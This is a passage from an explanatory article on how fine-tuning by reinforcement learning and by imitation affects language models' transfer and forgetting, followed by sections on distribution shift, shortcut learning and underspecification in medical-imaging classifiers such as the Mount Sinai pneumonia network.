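| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
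| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, but Gemma did neither. This difference may not come from the model family, because this Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while this Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions. Gemma also gained much less in maths, and some of its smaller changes may be noise. Whatever the cause, improvement in the subject the models were trained on didn't predict how their performance would change on other tasks.

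### Reweighting strategies the model already has

To explain the results, Cheng and colleagues looked at how Qwen solved problems before and after training. They had another language model sort 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions by strategy. Simplifying an equation and trying every possible case would count as different strategies, but using the same method with different notation would not. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the original answers used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list), six compared every pair of numbers and two used a third method. After training, all 16 used binary search.

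Their theory treats an answer as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training changes the first step as follows:

π_RL(valid) = π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

The left-hand side is the probability that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new task. π₀ is a probability under the original model. M is the set of strategies that work on the new task. S is the set of strategies with the most support from the training problems, where a problem counts for more the closer the network's internal representation of it is to that of the new task. S ∩ M contains the strategies in both sets. In effect, training sets the probability of every strategy outside S to zero and scales up the rest until they add to 1.

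Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before training, and training favours the set S = {A, B}, so π₀(S) = 0.8. For a task that either B or C would solve, the chance of using a valid strategy falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, because B is the only valid strategy in S.

| Strategies that solve the new task | Chance before training | Chance after training |
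|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training can therefore help with one task and ruin another, without adding or damaging any skill in carrying a strategy out.

The same training can also push two models in opposite directions. Suppose there is a fourth strategy, D, which training discourages along with C, and a task that either B or C would solve. If one model initially uses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, its chance of solving the task rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. If another starts with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, its chance falls from 0.4 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. These numbers are invented, but Qwen and Gemma could have diverged on identical problems in this way.

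The zero in the table is a limit that real training may never reach. The proof assumes that training runs to its end with only a tiny penalty for departing from the original model. It also assumes that the network's internal representation of each problem stays fixed and that the training problems don't overlap in it. Partway through training, the effect is smaller. Each strategy's weight on the new task is its old probability times its growth factor on each training problem, with each factor raised to the power of that problem's similarity to the new task. If B's probability has doubled on a single training problem with a similarity of 0.5, its weight on the new task rises by a factor of √2, about 1.4, before rescaling. A training problem with a similarity of zero doesn't change the weights.

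In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Reweighting could explain these new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers with a probability of 0.98^16, or 72%. However, 16 answers per question are too few to show that reweighting is the explanation.

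A model that relies on fewer strategies should do better on its first try and sometimes worse over many tries. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That drop is only two of the competition's 30 problems. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, both figures rose.

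*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) gives firmer evidence of the trade-off, with training in one subject and testing in another. Maths training raised the average success of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of instructions it could follow at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. A second model and a second test showed the same pattern. Most people ask once and would be better off, but someone whose unusual request needs a strategy the model rarely uses might never get a good answer.

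### Where gains spread and where they don't

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on each subject between the first and last steps of training.

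| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved a lot at maths whatever it practised, but it improved little at logic and puzzles unless it practised them directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had covered a lot of maths, less science and few such puzzles. This fits the reweighting account, since training can't make a strategy more common if the model almost never uses it.

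The maths column probably overstates the improvement in maths, though. Here the model rose from around 40% to 60.6% on MATH500 after logic training, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% on the same test for the same model before any such training. A good part of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer and put it in the expected form, which is useful and does carry over but isn't mathematical skill.

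Reinforcement learning on maths differs from the kind that makes chatbots pleasant in its prompts and the source of its reward, and Yin and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of the two. They trained the 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs, the reward came from a program that checked the final answer. In others, it came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without access to a correct answer.

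| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved maths and code almost as much as maths training did. Better formatting can't explain much of this gain. Only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers to the maths test had sound reasoning in the wrong format, and chat training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%. Maths training also improved conversation a good deal, but the score levelled off at about half of what chat training reached. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored no higher (30.3).

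The conversation scores call for some caution because one AI model gave the rewards and another scored the results, and both may favor the same kinds of answers. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, but it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a second test that corrects for length and layout.

Gains spread almost everywhere in Yin and colleagues' study but did not reach logic and puzzles in the other. This may be because Yin and colleagues did not test logic puzzles such as knights and knaves. Apart from conversation, they tested only maths, science and code, which pretraining is likely to cover well.

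Training on games can also improve performance on other tasks. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 100 games drawn with text characters. Its accuracy on 3,100 reasoning problems of other kinds rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% after maths training and 59.0% after code training. The lead over maths training is small, and its 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points accounts for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. On harder tests of competition maths and software repair, the changes were inconclusive.

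Other experiments also found uneven transfer. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practice at textbook proofs improved information search and reasoning with specialist knowledge, but not performance on every task. The paper suggests that constructing proofs is poor practice for following a prescribed procedure step by step. *ROSS* (2026), which retrained a 35-billion-weight model on its own earlier attempts, found that further maths training raised every code and instruction-following score it measured. Further code training lowered one maths competition score by 1.8 points and raised two others.

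The subject of the practice questions may even be secondary. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model answered questions about code or science while a teacher model corrected it. The student got better at maths without seeing any maths questions, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject.

The order and mix of training data also matter. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3% on a science test, but 25.4% after further training on maths. Training on maths first and science second gave a score of 40.8%. Training on logic, maths and science mixed together gave 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for training on logic alone.

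### Why imitation tends to forget more

The fall from 38.3% to 25.4% is an example of forgetting, the loss of an old ability during training on something new. Forgetting happens under reinforcement learning, but most comparisons find more of it under imitation. Cheng and colleagues also trained their two models to imitate 40,000 maths solutions by a larger Qwen model. Imitation raised Qwen's maths score on the 2024 AIME from 14.3% to 63.0%, nearly twice what reinforcement learning achieved. But Qwen's score for following instructions dropped from 66.2% to 22.0%, and Gemma got worse on every test outside maths.

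This is partly because reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that solves the training problems, while imitation rewards only what the teacher did. Suppose strategies A and B solve those problems, C doesn't, and the teacher always uses A. In the theory, a model that imitates the teacher ends up using A every time, so its chance of success on a later task that needs B falls from 0.3 to zero. Reinforcement learning would have raised it to 0.375. Imitation does less damage when the teacher's habits resemble the student's, which may be why imitating a Qwen model hurt Gemma more than Qwen.

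In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reproduced the effect in a tiny network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Both 4 and 8 were therefore correct for a picture of a 4. Imitation taught the network one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while reinforcement let it keep whichever it already tended to give. The network forgot more about clothing when trained by imitation than by reinforcement.

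How much the network forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original ones. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀ is the original network, π is the trained one, and the sum is over the possible answers y. If the original network answers "4" with probability 0.9 and "8" with probability 0.1, and training swaps these probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76. If training changes neither probability, the divergence is zero. A curve based on this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the tiny network and 71% in language models.

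Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and trained it to imitate them. The network forgot even less than it had under reinforcement learning. The forgetting evidently comes from imitating answers unlike the model's own, rather than from imitation itself. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the underlying difference is that imitation uses samples from a teacher, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model itself.

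Closeness to the original may not be enough, however. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own answers. But in its experiments, training the model to imitate only answers it had produced at the start still caused severe forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting. Since the initial answers also came from the model, it seems to matter that the examples are updated as the model changes.

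Even harmless differences in wording can cause errors when a network learns a new task by imitating a teacher. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but the teacher may prefer one of them. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved, for a model far simpler than a transformer, that imitating such a preference can by itself cause errors on an old task. Imitation raises the score of the preferred wording on prompts with features typical of the new task. Some prompts from the old task share those features, and on them the preferred wording can outscore the right answer. In their setting, a model that made no errors on the old task before training made some after imitation and none after reinforcement. The proof requires the teacher's preference to be stronger for one kind of answer than for another.

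Two more comparisons agree with this, on a smaller scale. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that solved 83% of a set of school maths problems solved 82% after imitation training and 88% after reinforcement. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested five component skills of reasoning, such as calculation and listing all possible cases. Imitation improved one or two skills and made others worse, while reinforcement kept the skills more even. Neither kind of training carried over much to tasks that don't involve reasoning.

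Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge all this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that researchers have run imitation training too aggressively. They varied the learning rate (the step size in training) and the number of examples per step. Two settings for teaching a model to use software tools differed by about one percentage point on the new task, but the gentler one kept 9.3 points more of the model's old abilities. In chemistry, a careful choice of settings gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 points of old abilities. Choosing by the chemistry score alone gained another 2.2 points but lost another 7.1.

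This is a serious problem for some of the earlier comparisons. Cheng and colleagues reported only one learning rate for imitation, 50 times the one they used for reinforcement. The two methods respond differently to the same rate, so the ratio alone doesn't prove the comparison unfair, but a lower rate for imitation might well have caused less forgetting. The learning rate doesn't explain the whole difference, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of settings for each method and still found a gap. Joshi and colleagues also found one on questions from the American bar exam, where well-tuned imitation gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method that trains on the model's own attempts gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Imitation does seem to cause more forgetting, but the difference is smaller than people thought and depends on the task.

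Models may also keep much of the knowledge they seem to forget. Joshi and colleagues saw most of the losses on tests where the model has to write out an answer, and few on tests that compare fixed options. The scores of Cheng and colleagues look similar. After imitation training, both of their models got 0.0% on multiple-choice chemistry, which is worse than guessing. The test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and models trained to imitate long solutions may have reached that limit before giving an answer. On a medical exam scored from the probabilities the model gives to the options, without a written answer, Qwen got 36.1% before imitation training and 36.4% after, so it had apparently kept its medical knowledge. A hospital still couldn't use such a model as an assistant, but the model might be fairly easy to repair.

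### What would reconcile the results

Most of these findings fit together if transfer depends on which strategies a model can use after pretraining, which of them the new training rewards, and which the next task needs. On this explanation, almost any training improves a model like Qwen at maths because it already has many mathematical strategies. Training helps little with logic puzzles because the right strategies are rare, and two models respond differently to training on the same problems because they start with different mixtures of strategies.

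This account is too easy to fit to results after the fact, because someone can explain any rise in a score by saying that training favoured the right strategies. Cheng and colleagues claim only that their results match the theory qualitatively. To test the theory properly, researchers could sample many of a model's answers to a new task, estimate how often it uses each strategy, and publish a forecast of which scores will rise and fall, all before training it. Repeating this on several models, with more than one training run each, would show whether the split between Qwen and Gemma was systematic or partly luck.

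Testing the pretraining explanation requires a different experiment. Companies rarely publish the full contents of their training data, so the claim that Qwen has seen few knights-and-knaves puzzles is a guess. Researchers could pretrain small models on mixtures that differ only in the share of logic puzzles, then see whether training on maths improves logic in some models and not in others. Scoring every test twice, once on written answers and once on the probabilities of fixed options, would help distinguish a loss of knowledge from a failure to write answers in the expected form.

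A more immediate problem in fine-tuning a general-purpose model is noticing damage to its old abilities. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training run, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that worked, so they had to test the old abilities directly. Most of these abilities rose and fell together, and three tests, of general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine tests. It is unknown whether the three tests would also catch the loss of an ability that none of the nine measured.

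## Why a network can pass its tests and fail in use

A network can pass a test of the right ability and still fail in use if the test cases differ from the cases it is later used on. The pneumonia classifier from Mount Sinai did well on new patients from its own hospital but worse on patients at the NIH. Networks fail like this for several reasons, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

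### What can change between the test and the ward

A distribution shift can change the inputs, how often each outcome occurs, or how the inputs relate to the outcomes. Mount Sinai and the NIH probably differed in all three.

The inputs differed partly because the hospitals X-rayed different people in different ways. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues believe that a substantial share of the NIH's patients were outpatients. Researchers call it covariate shift when only the inputs change and the right answer for any given picture stays the same. A perfect rule would still work after such a shift, but a network's rule is approximate. It is usually accurate on common pictures and less accurate on rare ones, so the network can make more errors if the shift makes the rare pictures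 common.

Pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common in Mount Sinai's X-rays as in the NIH's. Zech and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at each hospital so that it caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48.2% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 1.4% at the NIH. Even if the classifier had separated sick from healthy as well at the NIH as at Mount Sinai, the share would have dropped to about 2% because pneumonia was so much rarer there. The ranking score always compares one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, so a change in frequency alone doesn't affect it, and the classifier's lower score at the NIH needs another explanation.

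The hospitals also labelled their X-rays by different standards. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays used the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The NIH's labels were stricter. The same X-ray could therefore be labelled as pneumonia in one hospital and not in the other, and making a network better at reading X-rays would not remove that discrepancy.

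A new place can also have cases that the training data didn't include. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models* compared skin-cancer algorithms with expert dermatologists, and the algorithms did better in most categories. But on images from categories missing from the training data, the experts got 26% right and the algorithms 6%. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of these images malignant, which would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

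### A bound on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule for a yes/no question can do after a move. Call the place that supplied the training data the source, and the new place the target. For any rule *h* that the learner could return,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the rule's error rates in the source and the target. The divergence, *d*, measures how different the two sets of inputs are for this learner. Any two rules it could return may disagree more often in one place than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the source error rate plus the target error rate of the single rule that does best across both places.

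To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the best single rule for both the source and the target. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where *h* and *h*\* disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree in the target at most ½*d* more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Suppose a rule errs on 5% of source cases, half the divergence is 20 percentage points, and the best joint rule errs on 2% of source cases and 3% of target cases. The first rule then errs on at most 5 + 20 + (2 + 3) = 30% of target cases, though it may err on far fewer.

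A test on source data estimates only the first 5%. Estimating the divergence also requires inputs from the target, though these don't need labels. Measuring the joint error, λ, usually takes at least some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). If two hospitals with identical patients label 10% of the pictures differently, every rule must be wrong about those pictures in one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 10 points. When λ is too large, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct in the target, according to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018).

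Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the estimated divergence. Zech and colleagues trained such a network for a different purpose, and it identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Half the divergence is therefore close to its maximum of 100 points, so the bound allows the pneumonia classifier any error rate. The bound is useless as a forecast here, but it is still a good list of what a forecast would need. A bigger test at Mount Sinai would supply none of the missing items.

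### Shortcuts

Suppose a network could learn either of two rules for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. Rule A uses the appearance of the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every hospital. Rule B uses a mark that technicians at the hospital that supplied the training data tend to put on the X-rays of its sickest patients. Rule B is right 95% of the time at that hospital and 50% elsewhere.

On 1,000 new patients from the training hospital, rule B gets about 950 right and rule A about 900. Anyone who relies on the usual test will therefore pick rule B, whose accuracy drops by 45 percentage points at the next hospital. Testing more patients from the same hospital only makes this wrong choice more certain. Training has the same problem because it also favours whatever reduces error at the training hospital. Rule B would be more accurate overall only if more than eight in nine patients came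 from that hospital.

Rule B is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution for reasons unrelated to the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures come from networks learning shortcuts.

The pneumonia study contains a real example of rule B. Zech and colleagues trained one network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's when each group was tested separately, about the same as networks trained at a single hospital. Most of the apparent improvement came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861. In Indiana, where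 telling those two hospitals apart didn't help, the combined network scored 0.815.

To check the explanation, the researchers built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on new patients from both | Score in Indiana |
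|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored lowest on data from the same sources as its training set scored highest on the Indiana data. Indiana had so few cases of pneumonia that each score there is uncertain by several points, but all four imbalanced training sets produced the same pattern.

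The network identified the hospital partly from a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token wouldn't have helped much, because when the researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

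The other famous case, from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), is a network that sorted skin lesions into benign and malignant. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler, and the people who trained the network didn't notice at first.

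Dark frames around skin images may be a bigger problem than rulers. In a later count of public skin images, *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) found frames in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones. Rulers appeared in 29% of malignant cases and 21% of benign ones, which makes them a fairly weak clue. Adding a frame to test images also lowered accuracy more than adding a ruler did.

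Even a list of such objects may miss most of what a network uses. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) removed the colours inside each lesion, then its border, then any sign of its size. Networks trained on what was left still classified the lesions much better than chance. A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), marked seven suspected clues, including rulers, hair, ink and gel bubbles, by hand in more than 3,000 images and found no strong correlation for any one of them. Networks might combine many weak clues, but the more probable explanation, according to the paper, is that the clues they rely on are hard to find.

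### When the training data don't settle the rule

In the worked case, rule B beat rule A at home, but often many rules tie. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. The same training procedure could return many different rules that score equally well on the usual test, and which one it returns depends on accidents.

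One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for *D* days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 if β = 0.3 and *D* = 5 (0.3 − 0.2), and also if β = 0.15 and *D* = 20 (0.15 − 0.05). Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 6% in the first and about 30% in the second.

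Neural networks have far more parameters to fit than β and *D*. To see how much this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pretrained weights. They then ran stress tests, which probe how a network behaves under chosen changes. Some tests degraded the photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used new pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

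| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed from one another about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the standard test. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its scores on degraded photographs, so nobody could have used the standard test to pick the copies that would hold up better. BiT, which was pretrained on about 300 million images, did much better on every test, but its copies still differed from one another, so more data hadn't removed the ambiguity.

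All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated photographs. Their scores fell 56 points from the standard test, far more than the copies differed from one another. Underspecification explains why training that differs only in the random seed gives unequal results, but most of the fall has some cause that all the copies share.

D'Amour and colleagues also found differences between copies of medical networks. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, even after allowing for the smaller number of pictures (*p* = 0.007). Two copies produced equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but behaved quite differently on the fifth. Copies of a network for skin diseases also varied in their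 performance on different skin types. That evidence is weaker, since only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain.

The problem also occurs in language models and in models that aren't neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 100 versions of a language model for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. All had similar accuracy, but they differed greatly in how closely they associated professions with gender. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers also made 1,000 simple linear formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes. A formula's accuracy on British patients was only weakly related to its accuracy on other patients.

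### Whether the problem has shrunk

The loss in performance when networks are used on new data has probably shrunk for chest X-rays, and networks for several kinds of scan now transfer well. In other areas of medicine, the losses are as large as before.

*Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, based on 816,183 X-rays from seven collections. Networks trained at one hospital lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points at other institutions, on a ranking score out of 100, compared with 8.5 points for the Mount Sinai classifier. The comparison is loose because the newer figures average over several findings besides pneumonia. The researchers also converted the hospitals' labels to a common scheme, which removes some of the labelling disagreement present in Zech and colleagues' study.

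Two other sources report networks' scores both in their original setting and in new ones. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review from October 2025, collects six studies, most of which found small drops in score. *NeuroPlast*, from August 2026, tested two small networks in other countries without retraining them.

| Task | Source | At home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
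| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT (ranking score) | Review | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI (ranking score) | Review | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Spread of cancer to bone on CT (accuracy) | Review | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (accuracy) | *NeuroPlast* | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Skin lesions (accuracy) | *NeuroPlast* | 81.7% | 65.2% |

The X-ray network in *NeuroPlast* was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. In Qatar and Bangladesh it still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases, but it also wrongly flagged about four in ten healthy people. The skin network's failure was more dangerous, as the share of melanomas it caught fell from an already poor 45.2% in Vienna to 18.6% in Barcelona.

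For breast masses, *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* also reports a large loss on outside data, with the ranking score dropping by an average of 0.12 whichever network the researchers used. In lung ultrasound, *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that a model did well on data from one site but not on data from other sources. Most of the gap remained when the researchers kept only clips from ultrasound probes of the same shape, so differences in probe shape were not the main cause.

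Some drops in performance at a new hospital come from differences in the patients rather than from a network's failure to adapt to the hospital. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tested models at several hospitals, each time using models trained without that hospital's data. The usual comparison showed a performance gap at four of them. At three of the four, the gap shrank or vanished when the researchers counted only patients who resembled those in the training data. So the models often worked well at a new hospital for familiar kinds of patient, but this doesn't show that they would work well for unfamiliar kinds.

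It is also hard to predict from the type of shift how much performance a model will lose. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that build medical prediction models, includes two tasks where the models are tested on data from new hospitals. Simple baseline models kept 99% of their score on the intensive care task but 52% on the sepsis task, where the best of the agents' models kept 61%. The agents rarely checked for such problems, and they compared performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments.

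Published results may well be too optimistic. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026), only 18.8% of the studies reviewed had tested their models on outside data. Teams with stronger models may be more inclined to run that test.

Nearly all these medical failures happened to networks with one job, but general-purpose medical models have the problem too. Pathology now has its own foundation models, which turn pictures of tissue into lists of numbers that developers can use for many diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that the hospital could be predicted from these numbers more accurately than the tissue or the type of cancer. When classifiers built on the models mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the two pictures came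 from the same hospital. A larger comparison, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), gave 20 models robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the score, which depends on whether the pictures a model represents as similar share their biology or only their hospital.

A general model that answers questions about pictures did even worse. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on identifying types of bowel tissue. It got 40.6% right on one collection and 35.2% on another, neither of which it had trained on. A narrow network trained for this task got 91.1% right on the second collection. The general model's drop of about five points between collections looks small only because its accuracy was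 already low.

### What the remedies assume

The most natural remedy is to collect data from many hospitals. This relies on a shortcut that works in one hospital failing in another, so that only the intended rule works everywhere. It sometimes succeeds. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* trained a network on brain scans from many institutions, and the network reached a ranking score of 0.960 on patients from an emergency centre in Iraq. But at its default threshold it caught only 77.4% of the bleeds there, so that hospital would need to choose its own threshold. Among the 20 pathology models, those with more training data also tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692).

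Pooling data from several hospitals can backfire, as it did for pneumonia, if the disease is much more common at some hospitals than at others. The network can then use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. When Zech and colleagues balanced the rates in an experiment, they removed that clue, and the network got a lower score at the hospitals it was trained on, but one that better reflected its ability. Some shortcuts also work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It would pass tests all over the world but miss untreated patients, who need it most.

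Labelled cases from the new hospital help more directly. If training gives a weight of α to the target's error and 1 − α to the source's, Ben-David and colleagues show that the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). In the earlier example, ½*d* + λ was 25 points, so a weight of one half cuts the possible difference to 12.5 points. A heavy weight on a few cases makes the result noisy, so the best weight depends on how many there are. On the sepsis task in *Auto-MD-bench*, the baseline models kept 65% of their score with 500 labelled cases from the new hospitals, up from 52% without them.

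Stress tests depend on the testers knowing what will change. They catch differences that the ordinary test misses, and D'Amour and colleagues think choosing a better-behaved network need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test. But in their experiments, a copy's score on one kind of damaged photograph did little to predict its score on another, so every change that matters needs its own test. Training on deliberately altered images has the same limitation. Adding frames and rulers to training pictures made skin networks less sensitive to those features, but would not help with a clue that nobody has spotted. A careful team can list the scanners and patient groups for a pneumonia classifier, but nobody can write such a list for a language model with thousands of uses. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs as they arrive may help with the gaps.

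Invariance methods try to remove the clue from the network. One version, analysed in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), trains a second network to predict where each input came from, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. When this works, the divergence in the bound shrinks. The method relies on λ staying small, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that λ can become large during this training.

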